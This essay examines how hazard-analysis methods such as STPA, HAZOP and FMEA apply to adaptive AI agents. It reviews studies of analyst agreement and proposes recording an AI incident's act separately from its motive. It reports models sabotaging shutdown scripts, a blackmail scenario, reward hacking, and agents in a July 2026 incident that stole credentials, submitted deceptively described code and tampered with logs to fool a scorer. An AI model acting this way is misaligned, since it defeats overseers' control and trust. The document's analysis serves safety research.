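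An adaptive agent can also change its behaviour when it recognises a test, whereas a car behaves the same way in a crash test whether or not anyone is filming it. Suppose that one model in ten would sabotage its work, and that a test catches 90% of such models if they don't recognise it as a test. A model that passes then has only about a 1% chance of being a saboteur (0.01 ÷ 0.91). If saboteurs recognise the test and behave well during it, a model that passes still has a 10% chance of being one. A published taxonomy could make this worse by revealing to a model what its developers look for.

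These problems affect rating schemes most. HAZOP's guidewords and the four types of unsafe control action include no likelihood estimates that an agent's behavior could invalidate, and Gutfraind and Bier recommend HAZOP, among other methods. An adaptive agent can still find a deviation that the analysts missed, and unlike a faulty pump, it may search for one deliberately.

### States to prevent, whoever causes them

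Systems-safety engineers have a reply to much of this. Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, shift attention from the threat to the structure that let a system enter a vulnerable state. Their approach led to STPA-Sec, a security version of STPA. Its first three steps are the same as STPA's, and analysts add deliberate causes at the fourth, when they look for scenarios.

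The Stuxnet computer worm, discovered in 2010, shows why this can work. It damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site by changing their speed while the operators' screens showed normal readings. A broken sensor could also have hidden a dangerous speed. The state to prevent is the same in both cases, and a separate speed limiter would help with either, provided the worm couldn't reach it.

If both routes in the two-route example lead to a single vault, and a guard at its door stops 90% of attempts, the expected loss is 10 for both a passive hazard and an agent that picks the weaker route. Analysts then don't have to estimate which route an intruder will use. Classifying by dangerous state encourages them to look for a point that all routes share. This helps less if the routes never meet, or if the agent can keep trying. An agent that got two attempts at the vault would cause an expected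 loss of 19 unless the first failure raised an alarm.

A related reply is that STPA already allows for opponents, since an analyst can include in its worst-case environment someone who jams a signal or waits for a storm. This corrects the habit of dismissing unlikely coincidences, which is reasonable with passive hazards. If a monitor is offline for one hour in every 1,000, a random fault will occur during that hour only 0.1% of the time, but a patient agent can wait for it.

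### When the opponent is one of the controllers

Both replies were easier to defend when the opponent was outside the system. In *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Leveson (2020) argues for one definition that covers both safety and security, and for a broader security goal than keeping intruders out. A company that has put an AI agent in charge of its databases needs that broader goal because the agent already has access.

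The dangerous states are still worth listing, because "a program can read customer records without approval" is a hazard whether the agent was careless, had the wrong goal or was following a thief's instructions. The difficulty comes when analysts turn the hazard into a requirement and decide which part of the system should enforce it. In ordinary STPA, they might reasonably choose the agent, since it is the controller that grants access. The table shows what would have to change if the agent might be working against them.

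| Requirement | If the agent only makes mistakes | If the agent may be an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| No access without approval | The agent waits for approval | The database refuses access without an approval that the agent can't issue |
| The engineer learns about every change | The agent writes a log | Another program keeps a log that the agent can't edit |
| Access ends with the job | The agent closes it | Access expires automatically |

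The agent might still persuade the engineer to approve something harmful, especially if the engineer depends on it to know what the program does. The categories of dangerous state remain valid, but engineers have to replace or back up any safeguard that relies on the agent's honesty with one that doesn't.

The worst-case reply doesn't automatically cover a worst-case agent, because it assumes a worst-case environment, and an agent that controls the databases is not part of the environment. Analysts can add a worst-case agent without knowing its goals by assuming that it will give any command its permissions allow, at the worst possible moment. But as with exposure ratings based on permissions, nearly everything that an agent with general tools can do would then look urgent. Always preparing for the worst can also increase losses. In the two-route example, a defender who did so would accept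 a loss of 55 from a passive hazard when 19 was possible.

### Critics of STPA-Sec

Security researchers have found other gaps in STPA-Sec. Schmittner, Ma and Puschner (2016) set out the main criticisms in *Limitation and improvement of STPA-Sec for safety and security co-analysis*. As summarised in *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020), the criticisms are that the original method gives no guidance on intentional scenarios, leaves out data exchanges that aren't directly connected to controlling the process, and can't cover properties such as confidentiality.

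All three gaps matter for the July 2026 incident. The agents exchanged data through a message board that was not part of the intended control structure. The credential theft breached confidentiality, which need not make any physical process unsafe. An analyst would have needed guidance on intended scenarios to ask why an agent would attack a company unrelated to its task. Carlucci and colleagues' sabotage scenarios have the same gap.

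Some of these gaps are easier to close than others. According to *An STPA-based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis* (2020), a later version called STPA-SafeSec also covers losses unrelated to safety and gives guidance on security causes. The data-flow extension has analysts trace information as well as commands through the system, which would give them a reason to ask where agents could leave messages for one another. The paper criticizes STPA-Sec but also cites a comparison, on software updates for cars, in which STPA-Sec found more hazards than a rival method called CHASSIS. CHASSIS was better suited to tracing how information is used over its lifetime.

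*A Comparative Risk Analysis on CyberShip System with STPA-Sec, STRIDE and CORAS* (2022) makes the more basic criticism that STPA-Sec has no threat model from which to derive new causes. Young and Leveson chose not to begin with threats because defenders know little about them and can't control them. But analysts who never consider what an opponent wants may not think of the strange things it would do to get it. The paper suggests adding threats from STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of attack to look for on each component: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Several of these fit an AI agent well. For example, an agent giving itself new permissions would be elevation of privilege. But the checklist has no obvious place for an agent that stays within its permissions and persuades its supervisor to extend them.

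## Do systematic methods find more hazards, and do analysts agree?

Experiments can partly answer whether analysts who use STPA or HAZOP miss important threats. Engineers who recommend these methods claim that a team following a fixed procedure will find dangers that experts would overlook without one. They also expect another competent team to reach much the same results. Both claims matter for AI, because a developer that publishes a hazard analysis of its model is asking outsiders to believe that the list is fairly complete and doesn't depend on who did the analysis.

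To test whether systematic methods find more hazards, researchers need to know which hazards a system has. They could give analysts the design of a system that later had an accident, without mentioning the accident, and see who foresees it. If there is no known accident, they can pool the hazards that all the teams found and score each team against the pool, although the pool will omit any hazard that every team missed. Some teams also need to work without a method, so that researchers can compare the methods with unaided experts and not just with each other.

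Testing whether analysts agree requires repeating the analysis. *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2017) uses a definition of reliability that sets three tests. Repeating an analysis should give the same result, different teams using the same method and data should agree, and teams that choose their own methods and data should also agree, which is the hardest test. A method could pass all three and still be bad, because the teams could all overlook the same hazards.

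### Three methods and 21 students

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with two older methods, fault tree analysis and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Fault tree analysis works back from an accident to its causes, while FMEA starts with the ways each component could fail and works forward to the effects.

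The participants were 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, in three groups of seven. Each group analysed the software of a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using a different method for each. They had two hours of training in each method and two hours for each analysis. They listed safety requirements for the software, not hazards.

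| Method | Average share of all the requirements listed | Average share of the types of requirement | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

The differences in the first column are statistically significant. The students found the three methods about equally easy to use and understand. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner conclude that STPA seems to be the most thorough of the three but takes the longest.

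The first column is weaker evidence than it looks. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call it "recall", but the three averages add up to 100%. That could happen only if no two groups ever found the same requirement for a system or, much more likely, if a requirement found by three groups counted three times in the total. Counted that way, three identical lists would score 33% each. The figures therefore show that the groups using STPA wrote longer lists, but not that they found requirements the others missed. The STPA groups listed about a third more requirements than the groups using FMEA, but they also worked 23% longer, which could explain much of the gap.

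The second column is a better measure, because several groups can get credit for the same type of requirement. In that column, STPA's lead over FMEA shrinks to seven percentage points. Even that lead may be partly due to the scoring, since one of the two schemes that Abdulkhaleq and Wagner used to define the types came from Leveson's book on the theory behind STPA. The groups using STPA still missed, on average, 30% of the types that somebody found.

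Each average comes from only three group results, and only five of the students had any background in safety analysis. Professionals might do better with any of the methods, or might gain less from a procedure because they already know where to look for hazards.

### Two analysts and one braking system

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applies both methods to a system that warns a driver of a likely collision and brakes by itself if the driver doesn't react. One analyst used STPA and another used FMEA, and they took about the same time. The paper lists every hazard they found, so readers can check where the two lists overlap.

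The STPA analyst found 22 hazards and the FMEA analyst found 21, for a total of 30 distinct hazards. According to the paper's text, both analysts found 13 of these, only the STPA analyst found nine, and only the FMEA analyst found eight. In the paper's item-by-item matching, however, those counts are 11, 11 and eight, because two of the STPA hazards were broad enough to match two FMEA hazards each. By this second count, the STPA analyst found 22 of the 30 hazards and the FMEA analyst found 19.

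The two analysts found different kinds of hazards. Three of the hazards identified only through STPA involve the car braking unnecessarily. The STPA analyst found these by asking what would happen if a command came too early. The FMEA analyst instead identified a possible failure to hand over between automatic and manual braking, and an attacker impersonating one of the car's sensors.

That attacker is the only adversary on either list. In FMEA, analysts rank hazards by multiplying severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The handover failures scored 5 × 4 × 4 = 80, the joint highest of the 21. The attacker scored 5 × 1 × 3 = 15, the lowest, because the analyst judged an attack very unlikely. Sulaman and colleagues admit that the score can mislead and use this case as their example. Someone studying a misaligned agent could just as easily identify the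 right danger and then rank it last.

The eight hazards found only through FMEA count against the claim in *An STPA Primer* that STPA finds everything other techniques find. A better STPA analyst might have found them, but a better FMEA analyst might also have found the 11 hazards found only through STPA, so attributing the misses to analyst skill removes the evidence for STPA as well. Only one person used each method, so the differences could come from the people. If the findings of two STPA analysts overlapped no more than these two analysts' findings did, the choice of method would explain very little.

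Sulaman and colleagues also describe earlier comparisons that were more favourable to STPA. Analysts who used it on a procedure for aircraft changing height over oceans identified 19 safety requirements that were missing from two official documents. Those who used it on an unmanned cargo spacecraft found every cause that the older methods had found and some new ones. But the people who made such comparisons had often helped develop STPA. Teikari's (2014) review for the Finnish nuclear safety programme, *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems*, likewise reported that STPA had found faults in some systems that traditional methods missed. It called for more independent experience with STPA.

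The independent evidence suggests that the choice of method influences what analysts notice. Sulaman and colleagues cite an experiment in which FMEA worked better for failures inside a system, while a method based on descriptions of misuse worked better for failures in how people used it. In their own study, the analyst using STPA gave more detailed causes, especially missing and late signals, which Sulaman and colleagues attribute to the method's prompts. So a team with time for two analyses should probably use two different methods.

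The overlap between two lists also gives a rough idea of how many hazards both analysts missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The FMEA analyst found 11 of the 22 hazards on the STPA list, or half. If that analyst found half of all the hazards there were, then the 19 they found imply a total of 38:

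N = (n₁ × n₂) ÷ m = (22 × 19) ÷ 11 = 38

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of hazards on both. The analysts had found 30, so about eight would still be missing. The estimate assumes that all hazards are equally easy to find and that finding one through STPA doesn't make it more likely to turn up through FMEA. In practice, hazards that are hard to find with one method tend to be hard to find with the other, so the true number is probably higher.

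### Twelve experts and a driverless pod

Neither study had two teams apply the same method to the same system, so they can't show whether hazard lists are reproducible. The evidence on ratings is better. Khastgir and colleagues asked 12 people with experience of car safety assessments to grade two events under ISO 26262. Both involved a driverless pod with no steering wheel and a top speed of 25 kilometres an hour. In one, the pod drives into a pedestrian or cyclist, and in the other it brakes for no reason.

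The experts worked in three groups of four for four rounds and changed groups after the first and third. Before the third round, Khastgir and colleagues gave them rules for choosing the severity and controllability classes, based on factors such as the pod's speed and distance from the obstacle. The researchers gave no rules for exposure because they expected everyone to choose the highest class.

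| Round | Rules provided | Grades when the pod hits someone | Grades when the pod brakes for no reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | A, B, C | No grade, A, B |
| 2 | No | No grade, C, C | No grade, A, A |
| 3 | Yes | Three different grades, up to two levels apart | Three different grades, up to two levels apart |
| 4 | Yes | Three different grades, up to two levels apart | A, A, A |

In the second round, two groups of specialists called for the second-strictest level of care for the collision, while the third thought it needed no special precautions. A carmaker that had hired only one of these groups would not have known that specialists disagreed about the risk.

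The rules produced less agreement than their designers hoped. The groups agreed on a grade only once, in the last round, and even that was partly an accident. All three graded unwanted braking A, but two rated its severity S1 and the third rated it S2. A grade of A requires the severity, exposure and controllability classes to add up to 7, so the third group must have offset its higher severity rating with a lower class for exposure or controllability.

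Controllability ratings spread further apart once the groups had the rules. All three groups had agreed on the severity of the collision in the second round, but with the rules they no longer did. Exposure ratings also varied widely, which nobody had expected. No comparison group continued without the rules, so the agreement in the last round could have come from 100 minutes of discussion and mixing.

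Khastgir and colleagues blame the remaining disagreement partly on a shortened version of the rules, which left out details such as whether a collision was head-on. The experts filled the gaps with their own assumptions, so they rated slightly different events. One group also thought people from different countries saw severity and exposure differently.

Better rules might make experts' ratings agree more without making them correct. The experts were told not to question whether the rules were valid, and some of the rules are odd. If an obstacle is less than six metres and less than one second away, and the pod can brake fairly hard, the rules treat a pod moving at under 11 kilometres an hour as harder to control than one moving at 11 to 16, for no obvious reason. If that rule is a mistake, experts who followed it perfectly would agree on the wrong rating.

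### 3,000 cases of one malfunction

Engineers seem to agree much more in *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tests language models on 3,000 hazard assessments from industrial car projects. Every case involves the same malfunction, in which the car produces drive force that nobody asked for, but the road, weather, speeds and nearby traffic vary. Two safety engineers, trained on the categories and on difficult examples, independently reviewed each case and agreed about 90% of the time. A senior engineer settled the disagreements.

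This doesn't contradict the pod workshop. The engineers had practised together on one malfunction and were reviewing analyses from earlier workshops, which gave them a common starting point, whereas the pod experts had to rate an unfamiliar vehicle from a short description. Training and a narrow subject can apparently produce high agreement, but that agreement may not extend to a new kind of system.

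The figure of 90% also covers written descriptions as well as ratings, and Wu and colleagues don't correct it for agreement by chance. The correction can be large when one answer is very common. Suppose two reviewers each give the label "no grade" to 80% of cases and the label "A" to the other 20%. Even if they chose at random, they would agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the reviewers achieved:

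κ = (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69

If the two labels were equally common, chance agreement would be 50% and the same 90% would give a kappa of 0.80.

Wu and colleagues then asked nine language models to assess 1,000 of the cases, and scored their grades by macro-F1, which prevents a model from doing well by always giving the commonest answer. The F1 score for one grade combines precision (how many of the cases given that grade deserved it) with recall (how many of the cases that deserved it received it):

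F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of these scores over all the grades, so a rare grade counts as much as a common one. Suppose 70 out of 100 cases should get no grade and the other 30 should get A, B or C. A model that gives no grade to anything is right 70% of the time. Its F1 for "no grade" is 2 × 0.7 × 1 ÷ 1.7 = 0.82, but its F1 is zero for A, B and C, so its macro-F1 is about 0.21.

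GPT-5.5 had the best macro-F1 in the test, 0.261, and chose the right grade in 41.5% of cases. A few simple rules, such as giving the highest severity whenever a pedestrian or cyclist was involved, scored 0.171. The models often misjudged controllability. In one case, a car was already slowing from 40 kilometres an hour and someone was crossing 33 metres ahead. The engineers thought the driver could easily avoid the person and graded the event B, but a model rated it almost uncontrollable and graded it D.

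The more dangerous error is to leave a case ungraded when it should have an A, B or C. The models made that error in 14.9% of such cases, and in 41.0% when Wu and colleagues asked them to write out their reasoning first. Newer models may do better, but a safety team shouldn't assume that a longer explanation makes a rating more trustworthy.

We don't know how well an engineer from outside the project would have scored. The models had three worked examples for each case, while the reviewers had been trained, and the answers counted as correct were the ones the project's own engineers had settled on. Given how much the experts in the pod workshop disagreed, some of them might have scored badly on these cases too. Giving new engineers the same cases and the same three examples would show how much of the models' low score comes from poor judgement and how much from not knowing the project's conventions.

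Wu and colleagues conclude that current models are better suited to exploring and documenting hazards than to rating them. Their evidence on exploration and documentation is mixed. The models were very good at listing who was at risk, but the best score for describing how the event would happen in the given scenario was 0.20 out of 1. The models tended to leave out details such as a downhill road or the distance to the next car. Carlucci and colleagues, who had a language model draft their loss-of-control scenarios, were right to check the drafts themselves.

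### Testing the methods on misaligned AI

Engineers have long records of what goes wrong with brakes, and they agree on what a collision is. For misaligned AI the record is short, and most analysts learned about the possible failures from the same papers. This makes pooled lists much less useful as a standard. Suppose two teams each list 20 ways an agent could misbehave, and 18 are on both lists. The formula for estimating missed hazards gives a total of about 22 (20 × 20 ÷ 18), which is the number the teams have already found between them. The analysis would look finished even if neither team had considered that hundreds of agents might organise themselves on a message board.

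A fairer test would use incidents that analysts haven't heard of. AI developers have unpublished records of failures and near misses, and they could give an independent organiser the design documents from before each one. The July 2026 incident would no longer work, because everyone in the field knows how it ended. The organiser might recruit 40 teams and randomly assign ten to each of four conditions: no method, HAZOP, STPA, or both methods with half the time on each. All teams would be the same size and have the same number of hours. The teams without a method would be the control group that Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's experiment and Sulaman and colleagues' study both lack. Comparing the ten teams within each condition would show how far people using the same method agree.

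A vague entry such as "the agent does something outside its task" matches almost any incident, so a team that wrote enough of them would appear to have foreseen everything. To prevent this, judges could credit an entry only if the team had also recommended a safeguard that would have prevented the incident or revealed it in time. The judges should not know which method a team had used, and they should count false alarms, because a list of 500 hazards takes a developer a long time to review.

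Records of past incidents are seriously biased because they include only what somebody noticed. An agent that successfully hid its misbehaviour would be missing. Researchers could partly correct for this by training models to misbehave in specific ways, placing them in a simulated company and asking teams to analyse the company without telling them what was wrong. They could then score each team's findings against the known hazards, though these would include only the kinds that the researchers could think of and knew how to build.

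The same teams could also test whether shared assumptions bring ratings closer together. Khastgir and colleagues' experts disagreed partly because they had made different assumptions, and ratings of a hospital agent would vary for the same reason if one analyst assumed it could restart the network and another assumed it couldn't. All the teams would rate the same ten hazards twice. Before the second rating, half of them would agree on a written list of what the agent is allowed to do, what it can do and who could stop it. The other half would rate again without a list. If the ratings moved closer together only among teams with the list, developers should publish their assumptions with every rating. If the ratings stayed as far apart even with the list, the problem would more likely be the scale.

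## Can an AI's act be classified without knowing its motive?

Two analysts can agree on everything an AI agent did and still classify the incident differently because they disagree about why the agent did it. HAZOP's guidewords and STPA's four types of unsafe control action avoid this problem by describing only the act, such as giving a command too early or doing something other than the assigned task. Many AI taxonomies also divide incidents by cause, with separate categories for mistakes, wrong goals and deception.

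The case for classifying by act is that anyone with a reliable log can do it. If an agent deletes a company's backups, staff can record the deletion the same day and block further deletions without knowing why the agent did it. People can use the same record whether or not they believe AI systems have motives.

But the staff can't choose a response from a taxonomy of acts alone, because the right remedy depends on the cause, as it did for the agent that added faulty code. If the agent misread a folder's name, clearer names may be enough. If it wanted to stop anyone from restoring an earlier version of the model, the staff should stop trusting its reports and check everything else it has done.

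### Keeping the act apart from its cause

Erik Hollnagel, who studies human error, borrowed two terms from genetics to distinguish the visible form of an erroneous action (its phenotype) from its cause (its genotype). His phenotypes, as Bolton (2017) lists them, include starting an action too early, starting it too late and finishing it too soon. These closely match STPA's categories for timing and duration.

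Hollnagel's own method, described in *Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM)*, covers both levels, because an analyst uses it to link each visible error to individual, technological or organisational causes. Suppose an agent opens customer records before an engineer has approved the access. The agent may have misunderstood the rule, the approval system may have sent a misleading signal, or managers may have penalised delays. A motive is therefore only one kind of cause, and one act can have several causes.

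Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, offer a more detailed scheme for computer systems. They define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, which makes clear that naming a cause takes judgement. They classify faults from eight viewpoints with two options each, such as hardware or software, and consider 31 of the 256 possible combinations likely. They classify service failures separately, such as giving the wrong content or giving it at the wrong time.

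Two of the viewpoints concern motive. "Objective" is whether someone wanted to cause harm, and "intent" is whether they meant to do what they did. A programmer who mistypes a number neither wanted to cause harm nor meant to make the error. If the objective was malicious, Avižienis and colleagues don't classify intent.

"Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing" calls a deliberate fault without a malicious objective a "bad decision". A developer might leave out a protection to keep a system fast or cheap, or an operator facing an unexpected situation might break a procedure without realising what damage this could do. Often nobody recognises the decision as a fault until the system has failed.

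A taxonomy with only "accident" and "attack" has no category for bad decisions, which some well-documented AI misbehaviour resembles. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating. METR found that the models were aware users didn't want this and did it anyway. The cheating was deliberate, but a model can cheat on a test without wanting to hurt anyone.

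In Avižienis and colleagues' account, people who make bad decisions don't realise at the time that they are creating a fault, but these models apparently knew that they were breaking the rules. A scheme for AI should therefore also record whether the agent knew that the act was forbidden.

An AI threat taxonomy should also record the developers' part separately from the agent's. If training accidentally produces a wrong goal, Avižienis and colleagues' scheme would classify the goal much like an ordinary software bug, as a fault the developers introduced without malice or intent. That describes the developers fairly but leaves out what the agent later does in pursuit of the goal.

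### The shutdown experiments

In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether AI models would let people turn them off. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* explains that the ability to turn models off becomes more important as they work with less supervision. In the test, the models had to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, they learned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down.

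Some models interfered with the script and kept working. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Palisade's later paper, covers more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Some of them, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown. The models' behaviour varied greatly and depended on the wording and position of the instruction to allow the shutdown. Surprisingly, they obeyed it less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions.

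Some readers saw a desire for self-preservation in these results. Google DeepMind's interpretability team suspected a simpler cause, ambiguous instructions. The user had asked the models both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, without making clear which mattered more. For *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, the team built a similar test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times on each version.

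| What the user told the model | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| It might get a shutdown message and must allow the shutdown | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| As above, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| The shutdown comes only after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

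When the model failed to comply in the second version, its actions included reading the script, renaming it and removing the permission to run it. Its written reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. In 89% of these failures, the reasoning also included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 of their runs in each of the last three versions.

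The experiment found neither a strong drive to survive, which should have shown up when the model faced deletion, nor a determination to finish the task at any cost, which should have persisted despite the clearer instructions. But a weak preference for survival that gives way to clear instructions would produce the same results as confusion about the instructions, and the DeepMind team accepts that its experiment can't rule out such a preference. The 100% compliance also doesn't mean that failures are impossible. A model that failed in 0.3% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 runs without a failure, and would fail about 3,000 times in a million runs.

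Palisade had also tried clearer instructions and still found some resistance. DeepMind tested Palisade's wording and confirmed that it worked less well than DeepMind's own. Palisade counted successful sabotage, while DeepMind counted anything except immediately asking for the next problem. A model that looked at a file and then complied would pass Palisade's test and fail DeepMind's. Classifying by act therefore takes judgement too, but a written definition can settle that kind of disagreement.

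A definition would not have settled the argument in the comments on DeepMind's post. One critic argued that the models were already following the reasoning that safety researchers fear, since staying switched on helps with almost any goal. An agent can reach that conclusion in each task without any lasting wish to survive. One of the researchers replied that this kind of resistance is much easier to control, because a developer can tell the model that shutdown always comes first. The critic doubted that developers could foresee and forbid every harmful shortcut. For example, an instruction about shutdown wouldn't stop a model from reporting its user to the government.

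The two largely agree about what the models did and the immediate reason. They disagree about whether the same reasoning will cause harm elsewhere, which is what people most want a category of causes to predict. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly separates the claim that some current models resist shutdown in some situations from the claim that future models will do so even when resisting would lead to an existential catastrophe. It adds that most of the results for 12 of Palisade's 13 models could well count as evidence against widespread resistance.

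Another commenter pointed to a fictional scenario from which Anthropic had removed the conflict between goals. Most models still used blackmail to avoid being replaced by a new model with the same goals. Anthropic could not tell how much of this came from a desire for self-preservation, poor reasoning about the company's interests or suspicion of the setup, and suspected a mixture. A scheme that allowed only one cause per incident would force analysts to choose one without enough evidence.

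### The comparison with signing apes

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that researchers studying "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, have been too quick to see motives in AI behaviour. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realising it.

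Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in the AI research: reliance on anecdotes, a lack of control conditions, unclear theories and language that assumes models have beliefs and desires. One study of cheating at chess counted unexpected moves as "hacks" because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent. But the model could also have just played badly, so the definition assumed a motive when it was supposed to describe an act.

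"Deception" raises the same problem. As Summerfield and colleagues define it, a deceiver must give false information while knowing the facts. An analyst who has only the false statement can't tell deception from error, so a log should record "false report" unless there is evidence of what the agent knew.

A model's written reasoning provides some evidence of its motive, but it can be incomplete. In research that Summerfield and colleagues cite, models that had used a hint to answer a question mentioned it in only 20% to 30% of cases.

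One proposed explanation for the shutdown results is that the models wavered between two conflicting instructions. The suggested test uses a harmless subject. A model might waver in the same way if it were told to recommend one dessert but also learned that another was better. DeepMind's experiment supports this explanation for the models it tested. The comparison is less helpful for deciding what to record, because a company needs to know that its agent disabled a shutdown script even if the cause was innocent confusion.

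Summerfield and colleagues treat a model's motives as relevant to its risk. They respond to the objection that a dangerous ability is enough to worry about by arguing that a compliant model with that ability poses a different order of risk, because people can tell it what to do. They want researchers to vary the instructions and the training and measure how often the behaviour occurs, as DeepMind did when it investigated the shutdown results.

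### What the July agents wanted

The accepted motive for the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face changed within weeks. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* repeated the early explanation that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. In August, METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked.

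METR's evidence is fairly persuasive. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, so they no longer needed to steal flags. Many were also confident that their own tasks were impossible. But they thought the scorer would read the record of their work and reject any flag they had obtained in a forbidden way. They attacked Hugging Face because they hoped that records of other test runs there would show them how to fool this check, which OpenAI had never set up.

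Individual agents had other reasons for joining in. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack soon took part. According to METR, they realised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but thought the research would be useful to the group and were inclined to help their peers. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. "They wanted to pass the test" therefore reasonably summarises the group's aim but does not fully describe each agent's.

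This evidence avoids some of Summerfield and colleagues' criticisms. METR had about 1,300 records rather than a few anecdotes, and the instructions clearly limited each agent to one specified weakness in its target. But the conclusion about motive relies heavily on the agents' written reasoning. METR could not query the main model, so it could not change the instructions and see whether the behaviour stopped. Its remit also did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

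The AI agents that helped with the analysis also had trouble judging motives. One of the July agents had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and had given it a misleadingly innocent description. The first analysis agent failed to make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated the concern, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

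Even the record of acts was not fully reliable. About 7% of the agents in METR's data tampered with the log of their own actions. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the log showed "SPOOFTEST". The examples METR found were small and obvious, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer, not people. Still, a taxonomy based on acts needs logs the agent can't edit.

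Under Avižienis and colleagues' scheme, it is unclear whether the attack was malicious. The agents apparently had no wish to harm Hugging Face, which would make the attack a "bad decision" in the scheme's terms. But the scheme lists access to confidential information among the goals of malicious faults, and the agents certainly wanted that. Analysts can resolve this by recording the immediate aim (getting the data) separately from the further aim (passing the test).

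Knowing the motive also leaves much of the act unexplained. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, and METR thinks that impossible tasks pushed agents to look for ways to cheat. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* wanted to retire the test for this reason. In Hollnagel's terms, the impossible tasks would be an organisational cause, and OpenAI could remove them without changing its models' motives.

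### Recording a cause that may be wrong

A classification scheme should record both the form of an act and its cause, but in separate fields, so that analysts can correct the cause without reclassifying the act. The table shows how this could work.

| Field | Shutdown test | July 2026 incident |
|---|---|---|
| Act | The model disables a shutdown script | Agents break into another company's servers |
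| Did it know the act was forbidden? | Unclear | Yes, according to its written reasoning |
| Immediate aim | To keep working | To get information about the scorer |
| Further aim | Probably to finish the task | Mainly to pass the test, and for some to help other agents |
| Contributing conditions | Conflicting instructions | Impossible tasks and a shared route for messages |
| Evidence for the aims | Written reasoning and experiments | Written reasoning and messages |

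The last field matters because without it readers would give a guess the same weight as an experimental result. Analysts can also enter "unknown" for the aim, and often should. If they had to choose an aim, they would often be logging their own assumptions, and counts of "deception" would partly reflect how suspicious they were.

Recording the cause of an AI's act as "unknown" can cost a company money, because it may have to pay for a remedy that works against every likely cause. Suppose an agent has disabled a shutdown script, with an 80% chance that its instructions were unclear and a 20% chance that it has a wrong goal. New instructions cost $1,000 but help only in the first case. Restricting the agent's access costs $10,000 and works in both. If the agent has a wrong goal and the company fails to deal with it, the damage will be $100,000.

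New instructions alone have an expected cost of $1,000 + 0.2 × $100,000 = $21,000, so the company should restrict access instead, which costs $10,000. If it knew the cause, it would pay $2,800 on average (0.8 × $1,000 + 0.2 × $10,000). Not knowing costs it an average of $7,200, so it should be willing to spend up to that much to find out.

Some investigations cost far more. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of AI processing to investigate the July incident. No company will spend that much on every entry in its log, so METR proposes, according to The Decoder, logging incidents systematically and investigating the motives behind the most serious ones. Frequent minor incidents can also justify the expense. If 100 incidents like the one above shared a cause, finding it would be worth up to $720,000. The record of acts helps a company notice such groups, but the company would need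 to investigate more than one incident from each group because agents can do the same thing for different reasons.

Until someone investigates, the company should not treat "unknown" as "accident". In the example, restricting access has the lower expected loss whenever the chance of a wrong goal is above 9%. A developer that blamed the instructions for every unexplained case would keep rewriting them and leave the agent's access unchanged.

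## How far do present AI systems adapt to tests and safeguards?

A company can find out whether its agent behaves differently when someone is checking, even if the company can't tell why the agent did something. The objection about adaptive agents applies to an AI system only to the extent that the system responds to the measures people take, and some of those responses require no cunning.

Suppose a company trains a coding agent with a monitor that penalises it for deleting files. The agent may learn a habit of overwriting files instead, because the monitor never penalised that. It may recognise a test, perhaps because the customer's name is obviously made up, and behave better until the test is over. Or it may make a plan during a task to get around the monitor. The habit makes the agent an evolving hazard, and the plan a strategic one. Recognising a test makes a plan possible, but an agent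 may recognise a test and do nothing about it.

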